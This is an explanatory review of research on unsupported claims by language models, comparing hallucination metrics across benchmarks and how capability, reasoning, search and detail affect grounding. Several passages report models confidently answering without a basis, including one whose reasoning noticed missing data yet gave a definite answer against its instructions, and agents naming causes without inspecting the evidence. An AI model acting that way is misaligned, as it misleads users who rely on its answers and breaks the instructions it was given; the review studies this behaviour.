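# Whether more capable language models make fewer unsupported claims, and why detailed explanations add them

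## What is an unsupported claim, and how is it counted?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and explain data, but the models sometimes state things for which they have no good basis. This is commonly called "hallucination", though the meaning of the word varies. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text a user has supplied, whether or not the output is true.

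An unsupported claim, or ungrounded claim, is a statement in a model's output that neither the evidence available to the model nor its reliable knowledge justifies. Such a claim may still be true. Grounding is the degree to which a model's evidence supports its claims.

### True or false, supported or unsupported

Suppose a traveller asks a friend when the last train leaves, and the friend answers "11:14". That answer can fall into any of four cells.

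| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The friend reads 11:14 off the current timetable, and the train leaves at 11:14. | The friend has not looked and picks 11:14 because it sounds likely. The train leaves at 11:14. |
| **False** | The friend reads 11:14 off the current timetable, but the operator has misprinted it. The train leaves at 10:52. | The friend has not looked and picks 11:14 because it sounds likely. The train leaves at 10:52. |

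Most people use "hallucination" to mean an answer that is both false and unsupported. A false but supported answer is a different kind of failure. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo in 2021. The training data supports this answer, but it is out of date, and newer information would correct it.

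The true but unsupported answer is the easiest to overlook, because nothing goes wrong. The traveller catches the train and has no reason to complain, although the same friend, answering in the same way next week, may well strand him. Philosophers have long refused to call this knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) has the case of William, who flips a coin and believes, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true and he still did not know. The traditional analysis of knowledge requires justification as well as true belief, partly in order to exclude such guesses. (Luck can creep back in even then. A friend who reads last year's timetable in good faith, and finds that the time has not changed, has a justified true belief that is right by accident. Philosophers call these Gettier cases, and the counts below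 ignore them.)

A test of correctness misses unsupported answers that happen to be right. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026), an independent researcher, gave the model Qwen3-32B small tables of five candidates and asked which one, if any, uniquely qualified. One relevant entry was missing. Bronder told the model that missing meant unknown, and allowed it a single lookup to fill the gap. In 64 cases where the missing entry mattered, the model gave a definite but unsupported answer 21 times. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident, so the model scored 54 out of 64 on correctness but only 43 on support.

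Bronder could find the unsupported answers without consulting the answer key. A separate program filled in the missing entry with each permitted value in turn, and if the correct answer changed, the visible table didn't support any definite answer. The gap between the two scores carries over to ordinary use, but the near-even split between wrong and lucky answers is a poor guide to it, because the experiment paired every visible table with two hidden completions, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong.

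True but unsupported statements also turn up in ordinary text. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 news summaries by BART, an early summarising model. They found 862 items that a reader could not infer from the article and that did not simply misuse something in it. Of these, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. In one summary, the model changed the article's "Mr Juncker" to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. It had presumably learned who Juncker was during training. The article did not support the added detail, but what the model learned in training may have, so whether the detail counts as unsupported depends on what one accepts as evidence.

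### What counts as evidence

Models work in two settings. In one, the model answers from memory, with no documents and no search. In the other, it works from documents or data that a user supplies or a search tool retrieves.

When a model is given source material, a claim is supported only if it is stated in that material or follows from it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a document says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but unfaithful to the document. How strictly to apply this rule is disputed. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found no consensus on whether a summary may add true background knowledge, but leaned towards allowing it when it improves the summary. Adding Juncker's title to a news summary probably does help the reader. But someone asking what a contract or a set of test results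 establishes needs the strict rule, because an addition from the model's memory looks the same as a finding from the file.

When a model answers from memory, there is no source text to check its claims against. Bang and colleagues use the training data as the standard, and build questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. They don't count content as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This is a lenient test of whether a claim is justified, since a large crawl of the web contains some page in favour of almost anything.

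Reliability is a better guide to whether a claim is supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some philosophers consider a belief justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. It also describes Albert, who takes a history quiz and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, though he believes he is guessing. He gets most of the other questions right too, which suggests that he learned and retained the facts. By the same reasoning, a model's answer from memory is supported when the model reliably gets questions of that kind right. By contrast, OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of the researcher Adam Kalai's dissertation, gave three different titles, all of them wrong. If one had been right, it would have been a lucky guess, like William's about the coin.

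Reliability is a matter of degree, and so is support in general. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga the idea that warrant comes in degrees and is distinct from truth. A friend who took the last train a month ago has more to go on than one who has never taken it. The table's two columns divide a continuous scale, so anyone who counts unsupported claims has to decide where the dividing line goes.

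The two settings need separate scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models in both. On questions answered from memory, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2%. On long answers that had to stay within a supplied document, the newer model scored 69.0% and the older one 74.2%, a decline that a single average would have hidden.

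### Claims, explanations and reasoning

A long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits model-written biographies into short statements that each carry one piece of information. It calls these "atomic facts", though "atomic claims" is a safer name because many turn out to be false. The 2023 version of ChatGPT produced about 35 of them per biography, and 40% of its sentences combined supported and unsupported claims.

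Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a check finds supported:

factual precision = supported atomic claims / all atomic claims

ChatGPT scored 58%. Here "supported" means supported by Wikipedia, which Min and colleagues chose as the source for the check. The model may not have relied on Wikipedia for its claims. A lucky guess that matches Wikipedia therefore counts as supported, but a true detail is counted as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it.

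The number of claims also depends on how one splits the text. "She won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships" can count as one claim or as three, about the medal, the event and the year. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which different splitting methods produced averages of between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography. Two precision scores are comparable only if they come from the same method, and this problem also affects automatic tools for splitting and checking claims.

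Many of the claims in a long answer belong to its rationale, the model's explanation of its answer. A rationale can be wrong even when the answer is right. In a case from *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a model recommended vectorizing a program, which means having it process several numbers at once. The change made the program faster, but the model had wrongly attributed the gain to fewer cache misses (delays while the processor fetches data from slower memory). Testing only the recommendation would not have revealed this error.

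A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model produces before its final answer, often hidden from the reader. The answer may not agree with it. In one of Bronder's examples, the model noted in its chain of thought that a missing entry could change whether a second candidate qualified. It then treated the entry as a "no" and gave a definite answer, although the instructions had prohibited this.

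### Counting answers

Most large tests avoid these complications by asking short questions with one correct answer. The model can be right, be wrong, or abstain, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of recall from memory by the company Artificial Analysis, adds a grade for partly correct answers. One of its questions asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

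Let *N* be the number of questions, *C* the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong ones, and *A* the number on which the model abstained or was only partly correct, so that *N* = *C* + *W* + *A*. Then:

- accuracy = *C* / *N*
- share of wrong answers = *W* / *N*
- hallucination rate = *W* / (*W* + *A*)

The hallucination rate is the proportion of questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, keeps this definition.

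The three counts can move in different directions. In a hypothetical example, an older and a newer model each answer the same 100 questions.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (*C*) | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong (*W*) | 30 | 24 |
| Abstained or partial (*A*) | 30 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 70% |
| Share of wrong answers | 30% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 30/60 = 50% | 24/30 = 80% |

The newer model knows more and makes fewer errors, and its hallucination rate has risen from 50% to 80%. There is no contradiction, because the counts obey a simple identity:

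share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

For the older model this gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and for the newer one 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The newer model gives fewer wrong answers overall because it fails on half as many questions, even though it answers a larger share of those wrongly instead of declining to answer. A user is therefore less likely to get a wrong answer to a question from this set, but is worse off if they rely on the model to decline when it can't answer correctly. The two hallucination rates also cover different questions, since each includes only the ones that model missed, and the 30 that the newer model missed may well be harder than the 60 that the older one missed.

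Published figures use several denominators under similar names. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, so the rates are 75% and 26%. The Artificial Analysis formula divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, which gives 99% and 33%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides one of its hallucination counts by all responses except abstentions, which would give 76% and 54%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for health care, uses a measure close to the Artificial Analysis one, the share of incorrect responses that are not refusals. The newer model has the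 lower rate in all three calculations, but the gap ranges from about 22 to about 66 percentage points.

These formulas all sort answers by correctness, so they measure unsupported claims only indirectly. A lucky guess counts toward *C*. The chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 365 for a birthday, as OpenAI points out, but 1 in 4 on a multiple-choice question with four options. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken source counts toward *W*. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that tests of this kind also fail to separate confident errors from those the model expressed with suitable doubt. When a test supplies the evidence, researchers can directly measure the share of correct answers that lack adequate support (the conditional unsupported rate). Jackson and colleagues' test also leaves out unsupported claims in explanations, because its prompt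 tells the model to give only the answer.

### Capability

Capability here means general performance on tests scored for correctness, such as coding, reasoning and knowledge tests. Developers and journalists often reduce it to one number, such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's breakdown of version 5.0, accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate on that test makes up another 5%. Part of any correlation between the index and the hallucination rate therefore comes from how the index is calculated.

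Capability also combines several things that may affect grounding differently. One is size, the number of adjustable values in the model. Another is stored knowledge, which reduces the number of questions that call for a guess but does not determine how the model handles the rest. A little knowledge may even make those questions harder to handle. OpenAI remarks that a small model with no Māori can simply say so when given a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. A third is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The extra steps can help it detect a gap in the evidence, but they can also lead it to justify an answer despite the gap, as in Bronder's example.

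Three questions follow. Do unsupported claims become rarer as models become more capable, both when they answer from memory and when they answer from supplied evidence? How does adding detail affect the number of unsupported claims, given that every added fact or reason is one more claim that needs a basis? And how can a measurement distinguish grounding from capability when the usual scores give full credit for a lucky guess?

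## Do more capable models make fewer unsupported claims when they answer from memory?

Newer and larger models give fewer wrong answers from memory across all the questions asked, because they know more of the answers. There is much less evidence that they have become better at declining questions whose answers they don't know, and some of the most knowledgeable models decline very few of those.

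In the first well-known study of the subject, *TruthfulQA* (2021), the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions to draw out common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and put them to several families of language models. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models more closely imitate their training text, including the misconceptions it repeats. They also counted noncommittal replies as truthful, and the larger models gave fewer of those.

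The trend did not last. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions before it was trained on human feedback, but much better afterward. Misconceptions are also a special case, because a model that repeats a popular myth has some basis for it in its training data, even if a poor one. More recent tests mostly ask about obscure facts, for which a model may have no basis at all.

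### Obscure facts

AA-Omniscience, the recall test whose hallucination rate the previous section defined, is one such test. Jackson and colleagues published v1 in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For instance, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The program also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard.

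The model gets no documents and no search tool, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score, the Omniscience Index, sets wrong answers against correct ones. In the notation of the previous section:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*C* − *W*) / *N*

Partial answers and abstentions neither add to nor subtract from the score. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36 in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero, and the highest, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

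Jackson and colleagues compared these results with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which did not yet include AA-Omniscience, so the two measures did not overlap as they do now. They found that general intelligence did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had strong general scores but guessed so often that they did badly on the Omniscience Index. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did better on it than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, both of which have broader abilities. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy rose clearly with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. The evidence is a set of scatter plots and named examples, with no correlation coefficient. It shows that a general score is a poor guide to the hallucination rate, but not that the two are unrelated.

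On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave v1 figures from the same test for two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The table lists these figures beside those for four models from the original paper.

| Model on v1 | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
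| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the other two columns by the identity in the previous section. For Claude 4.1 Opus, both error figures follow from its accuracy and its index.)

The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67% in ten months. GPT-5 and Grok 4, which shared the top accuracy in 2025, answered 49% and 39% of the questions wrongly, while Fable 5.1 answered 24% wrongly. Most of that improvement comes from higher accuracy. When Fable 5.1 lacks the correct answer, it still gives a wrong one 73% of the time, a rate between those of Grok 4 and GPT-5. Claude 4.1 Opus, an earlier model from the same company, did so only 49% of the time. At that rate, Fable 5.1 would have answered about 16% of the questions wrongly instead of 24%.

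The step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows the same thing on a small scale. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers also rose by about 1.8 points, from 22.0% to 23.8%. Artificial Analysis reports that the newer model attempted 93.4% of the questions, and that the two effects cancelled out in the index. (Some answers credited to the Fable models come from an older one. Anthropic's system can pass messages flagged for safety to Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this in about 8% of tasks when it ran Fable 5 on the whole Intelligence Index.)

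Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet its share of wrong answers equals Fable 5's because it gave a definite right or wrong answer to just 38% of the questions. A later and more extreme case is MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. In September 2026 it had the lowest hallucination rate on v1, at 1%, according to the leaderboard that accompanies the test by Jackson and colleagues. This means it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right. Accuracy on this test depends strongly on size, so a model this small can have answered few questions correctly and almost certainly declined nearly all of them. A model that declines this often makes few false claims but is of little use as a source of facts.

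### The current version of the test

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to v1.1 of its question set, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowers most models' scores, so v1 and v1.1 scores can't be compared. The company has published only some of the questions. Across 86 models, it found almost identical scores on the published and private questions, which is some reassurance that models have not simply memorised the published ones.

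On 1 November 2026, Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on v1.1, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by its Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%. Carbon had the highest net score (formerly called the Omniscience Index), at 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so we can use these figures to estimate how each model's answers divide.

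| Model on v1.1 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most about 48% | 2% to 4% | at least about 50% | 4% |

(The limits for Argon follow from its absence from the three highest net scores, which means that it scored no more than 46.)

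Out of every hundred questions, Carbon gets about nine fewer right than Fable 5.1 and about seventeen fewer wrong. A model can therefore know a great deal and still often decline to answer. Argon's 4% is less impressive than it seems, because Argon left at least half the questions without a full answer, but it still made very few errors.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably falls between these models. It led v1 in September 2026 with an index of 44, and its accuracy was at most 65%, the accuracy of the model in third place. It therefore answered at most about 21% of the questions incorrectly, and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%.

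### Long answers with citations

Questions in AA-Omniscience call for a name or a number. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations closer to ordinary use. It used 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model being tested was instructed to cite a source in the text for each factual claim.

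An automatic judge then split the answers on law, research and medicine into individual claims and checked up to five from each answer. It searched the web for the cited source and read the full text, including PDFs. A claim failed if the source did not exist or did not contain what the model attributed to it. For example, one model cited the real paper behind the SimpleQA test for the claim that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

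Under this strict standard, a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, which is one reason the rates are so high. The judge is also imperfect. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. Errors of that size could explain a gap of two or three points between models, but not a large one.

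Without web search, each company's more capable models had lower rates than its less capable ones. The figures below are percentages of claims, except for coding, where Fan and colleagues counted whole answers with at least one invented package, import or function call.

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
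| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |

Going from GPT-5-nano to the full GPT-5 cut the rate of unsupported claims by more than 20 points in law and coding, but by only 6 in research and less than 3 in medicine, the two subjects that depend most on the detailed contents of particular documents. GPT-5.2 did better in both. With reasoning switched off, its rate averaged 58.8% across subjects, so most of the improvement over GPT-5 came with the new version and a smaller part with reasoning.

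Capability predicted the rate much better within a family of models than between families, perhaps because models from one company share much of their training. Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 Thinking, two Chinese open-weight models, had rates of 80.1% and 77.1%, close to those of the smallest GPT-5 and Claude models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* notes that these two models are normally competitive with leading models on other tests.

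Rates also rose over the course of a conversation, except in coding. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that the model builds on its earlier mistakes because it receives the whole conversation as input each time. Rates fell in coding conversations, probably because these tended to narrow from a broad request to fixing a single function.

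### What web search and extra reasoning changed

A model that can search the web no longer answers from memory alone, but testing it helps show what kind of error remains. Search reduced the average rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. However, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal questions with search, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding.

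For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated references that failed from contents that failed.

| Research questions | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Both models almost stopped citing sources that do not exist. Most of the remaining errors cite a real source for something it does not contain, so checking only that the reference exists would miss them. The rate of these errors, calculated by subtracting reference failures from the overall rate, fell from about 45% of claims to about 23% for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 Thinking, from about 47% to 46%. Fan and colleagues link the difference to the sources the models used. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often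 retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that it could find but not open.

Fan and colleagues also varied how much reasoning two of the models did before answering legal questions. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, then rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, from 46.2% at low to 44.8% at high.

More reasoning also produced longer answers with more references and more claims. The judge checked 1,184 claims from Opus 4.5 at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. Applying the two rates to those totals gives about 547 unsupported claims at low effort and 651 at high effort, an increase of almost a fifth even though the percentage fell slightly. The real increase may be larger, because the judge took at most five claims from any answer. These figures come from finished products run at different settings,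 so controlled studies that isolate reasoning training are a better guide to its effect.

### Little-known facts and invented ones

The high rates in HalluHard could mean that models make things up freely, or only that they struggle with details they have only partly learned. To find out which, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some were about research papers with fewer than 50 citations or works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. Others had the same wording but were about papers and artworks that do not exist.

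The models tended to decline questions about invented items but answer questions about obscure real ones, often wrongly. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training data, which is itself a clue that something is wrong, whereas an obscure real one appears there a few times. The model recognises the real item without having learned much about it, and has an incentive to guess because a guess has some chance of being right. This fits OpenAI's Māori example, in which a little knowledge makes it harder to judge when to decline. But the experiment does not test this idea directly, because it compared kinds of question rather than the same model before and after learning more.

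### Requests that cannot be met

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, found much less caution about invented things. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no code can satisfy. Some requests named a software package that nobody has published. Others required something mathematically impossible, such as a program that counts the distinct items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. A proper response points out the problem. Dasu and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it instead supplied ungrounded code or claims, even with a warning.

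In one case, a user on a deadline asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. No such package exists. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, sample code, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models made the same mistake. This can be dangerous because an attacker who registers the invented name can get malicious code onto the machine of anyone who follows the instructions.

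Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. The remaining responses were sound in other ways, such as correcting a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matched requests that did have a solution, so they had plenty of room to refuse more without turning down good requests.

Dasu and colleagues plotted each model's hallucination rate against its number of parameters, separately for different kinds of request. Grouping the models by size gives these averages:

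| Parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The third column of percentages is a subset of the second. Larger models did clearly better on theoretical impossibilities, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between size and hallucination rate (−1 would mean that every larger model had a lower rate). The correlation was −0.47 for things that could exist but don't, which with only 17 models could be chance (*p* = 0.059). The likely reason for the difference is that models can learn what mathematics rules out from textbooks and papers, while hardly any text records that a package was never published.

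The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so part of the trend may come from better training rather than size. Comparing related models partly separates the two effects, and size can help within a family but does not do so reliably. OpenAI's gpt-oss comes in sizes of about 20 and 120 billion parameters with much the same training, and both versions hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger one was slightly better on theory, at 26% against 30%, and no better on plausible inventions. But the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion.

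### Why the benchmarks disagree

In HalluHard, more capable models tend to hallucinate less than others in the same family, but the most accurate model in AA-Omniscience has a high hallucination rate. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the tests use different denominators to calculate their rates.

HalluHard divides unsupported claims by all the claims that the judge could check. Abstentions contain no claims, so they don't affect the rate, while every additional supported claim lowers it. AA-Omniscience instead divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. In its v1 results, this gives hallucination rates of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 64% for Claude Fable 5. Dividing the same wrong answers by all answers that were either right or wrong, which is closer to HalluHard's method, gives 58%, 46% and 25%. Claude Fable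 5, the newest and most knowledgeable of the three, moves from worst to best. Only the second rate measures how far a reader can trust an answer that the model has given.

The requests counted in the code study have no correct solutions, so a model can't lower its rate by knowing the answer, only by recognising that something is wrong. The AA-Omniscience rate is similar in this respect, and both give a less favourable picture of capability than HalluHard does.

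A test's difficulty affects the rate of unsupported claims it measures. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had rates as low as about 1% without web access on LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics. The full GPT-5 had a rate of 71.8% on HalluHard, which includes rarely cited papers by design and requires a source for each claim. Neither figure is GPT-5's general rate. AA-Omniscience also uses questions chosen to be hard for leading models, so its results do not show how often those models err on the questions people usually ask.

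Abstaining is also easier in some tests than in others. AA-Omniscience explicitly invites the model to say when it doesn't know. HalluHard's main questions call for a full answer with sources, and the same models abstained much more when Fan and colleagues asked them short questions. In the code study, the request is worded as if the package exists and asks the model to do the task. That may explain why models so often treated invented packages as real but tended to decline questions about invented papers, although the two studies also used different models.

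Dasu and colleagues presented the code requests in ten ways, and the results support this explanation. Models hallucinated on 64% of the requests worded as routine work on internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. The package name mattered even more. Models accepted a misspelled version of a real package 14% of the time, but a correctly spelled, fictional npm package 94% of the time. Across the whole study, differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models for 15%.

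## Do more capable models keep closer to the evidence they are given?

Given documents or data to work from, more capable models answer correctly much more often than less capable ones. But in the most direct test, their correct answers are unsupported about as often as those of less capable models. In other tests, how closely a model keeps to the evidence often depends more on its instructions or the company that made it than on its general ability.

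### Right answers without an investigation

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested models on faults in data pipelines. A data pipeline is a chain of tables and programs in which each step computes its figures from earlier ones. The models worked as agents, able to take a series of actions on their own, such as opening tables, reading logs and running queries. Each agent saw a symptom, usually at the far end of the chain, and had to name the object that caused it.

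In one example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the expected $127 million, though nothing has crashed. The error comes from three steps back, where a table of exchange rates is supplying the previous day's rates. That table feeds one that converts payments into dollars, which feeds a revenue table, which feeds the dashboard. Kwok and colleagues also planted false leads, including a report attributing the error to the dashboard's own query.

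Because they introduced the fault themselves, they knew the cause and the objects that connect it to the symptom. These objects make up the accepted evidence path, which here consists of the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables. Evidence recall measures how much of the path an agent looked at:

evidence recall = objects on the path that the agent inspected / all objects on the path

Suppose two agents both correctly name the exchange-rate table. One inspects the rates and the payments and traces the links to the dashboard, so its evidence recall is 1. The other reads only the dashboard figure and a build log (a record of the pipeline's last run) and then guesses. It gets credit for one of the three objects, so its evidence recall is 1/3. Kwok and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. A correct answer at or above it counts as grounded, and a correct answer below it counts as unsupported.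 This gives the conditional unsupported rate:

conditional unsupported rate = correct answers with evidence recall below 0.5 / all correct answers

The benchmark has 83 environments and 21 kinds of fault, but the model ranking uses only 64 tasks, which each model attempted twice. These are the results for the seven models that Kwok and colleagues class as proprietary.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct and grounded | Correct but unsupported | Conditional unsupported rate |
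|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 10.9% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 9.4% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 3.1% | 16.0% |

Average accuracy was 48%, and the average conditional unsupported rate was 18%. The best model solved more than three times as many tasks as the worst, but the unsupported rate stayed between 15% and 23% and did not rise or fall steadily with accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was −0.25, which could easily be chance with only seven models (*p* = 0.59).

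A regression on the 431 correct answers pointed the other way. The odds that a correct answer lacked support rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each standard deviation of accuracy, but the 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.4 includes 1, so there may be no effect. Neither result shows whether the rate changes with capability. The intervals for the models' rates are wide, at 0% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% to 44% for Grok 4.5, so the study could have missed a difference of several points between strong and weak models.

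Smaller open-weight models varied more. Two of them had rates of about 60%, but these were based on only five and eight correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate in the ranking, at 6%, although it solved only 28% of the tasks.

### The total and the rate

The total number of unsupported correct answers can rise with capability even when their share of all correct answers stays the same. If two agents each attempt 100 tasks and a fifth of each agent's correct answers are unsupported, the agent with more correct answers also has more unsupported ones.

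| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 70 |
| Correct and grounded | 16 | 56 |
| Correct but unsupported | 4 | 14 |
| Conditional unsupported rate | 4/20 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |

The stronger agent gives more than three times as many unsupported correct answers because it gives more correct answers overall. It is no more likely to have skipped the investigation for any given correct answer. The real results follow this pattern, with 4 unsupported answers among 25 correct ones for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13 among 88 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

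Someone who audits all the correct diagnoses will therefore find more unsupported ones from the stronger agent. But a user, who doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are correct, is still much better off with the stronger agent, because 56 of its 100 answers are correct and grounded, compared with 16 for the weaker one.

### Shortcuts

All 75 unsupported correct answers in the seven-model comparison came from tasks with a visible failure, such as a build that stopped with an error. On silent faults like the one in the exchange-rate example, all 105 correct answers met the threshold. This is probably because an error message can reveal the cause. In a pilot on renamed columns, where the error message showed which column was at fault, GPT-5 found the cause every time but inspected only 37% of the evidence path on average.

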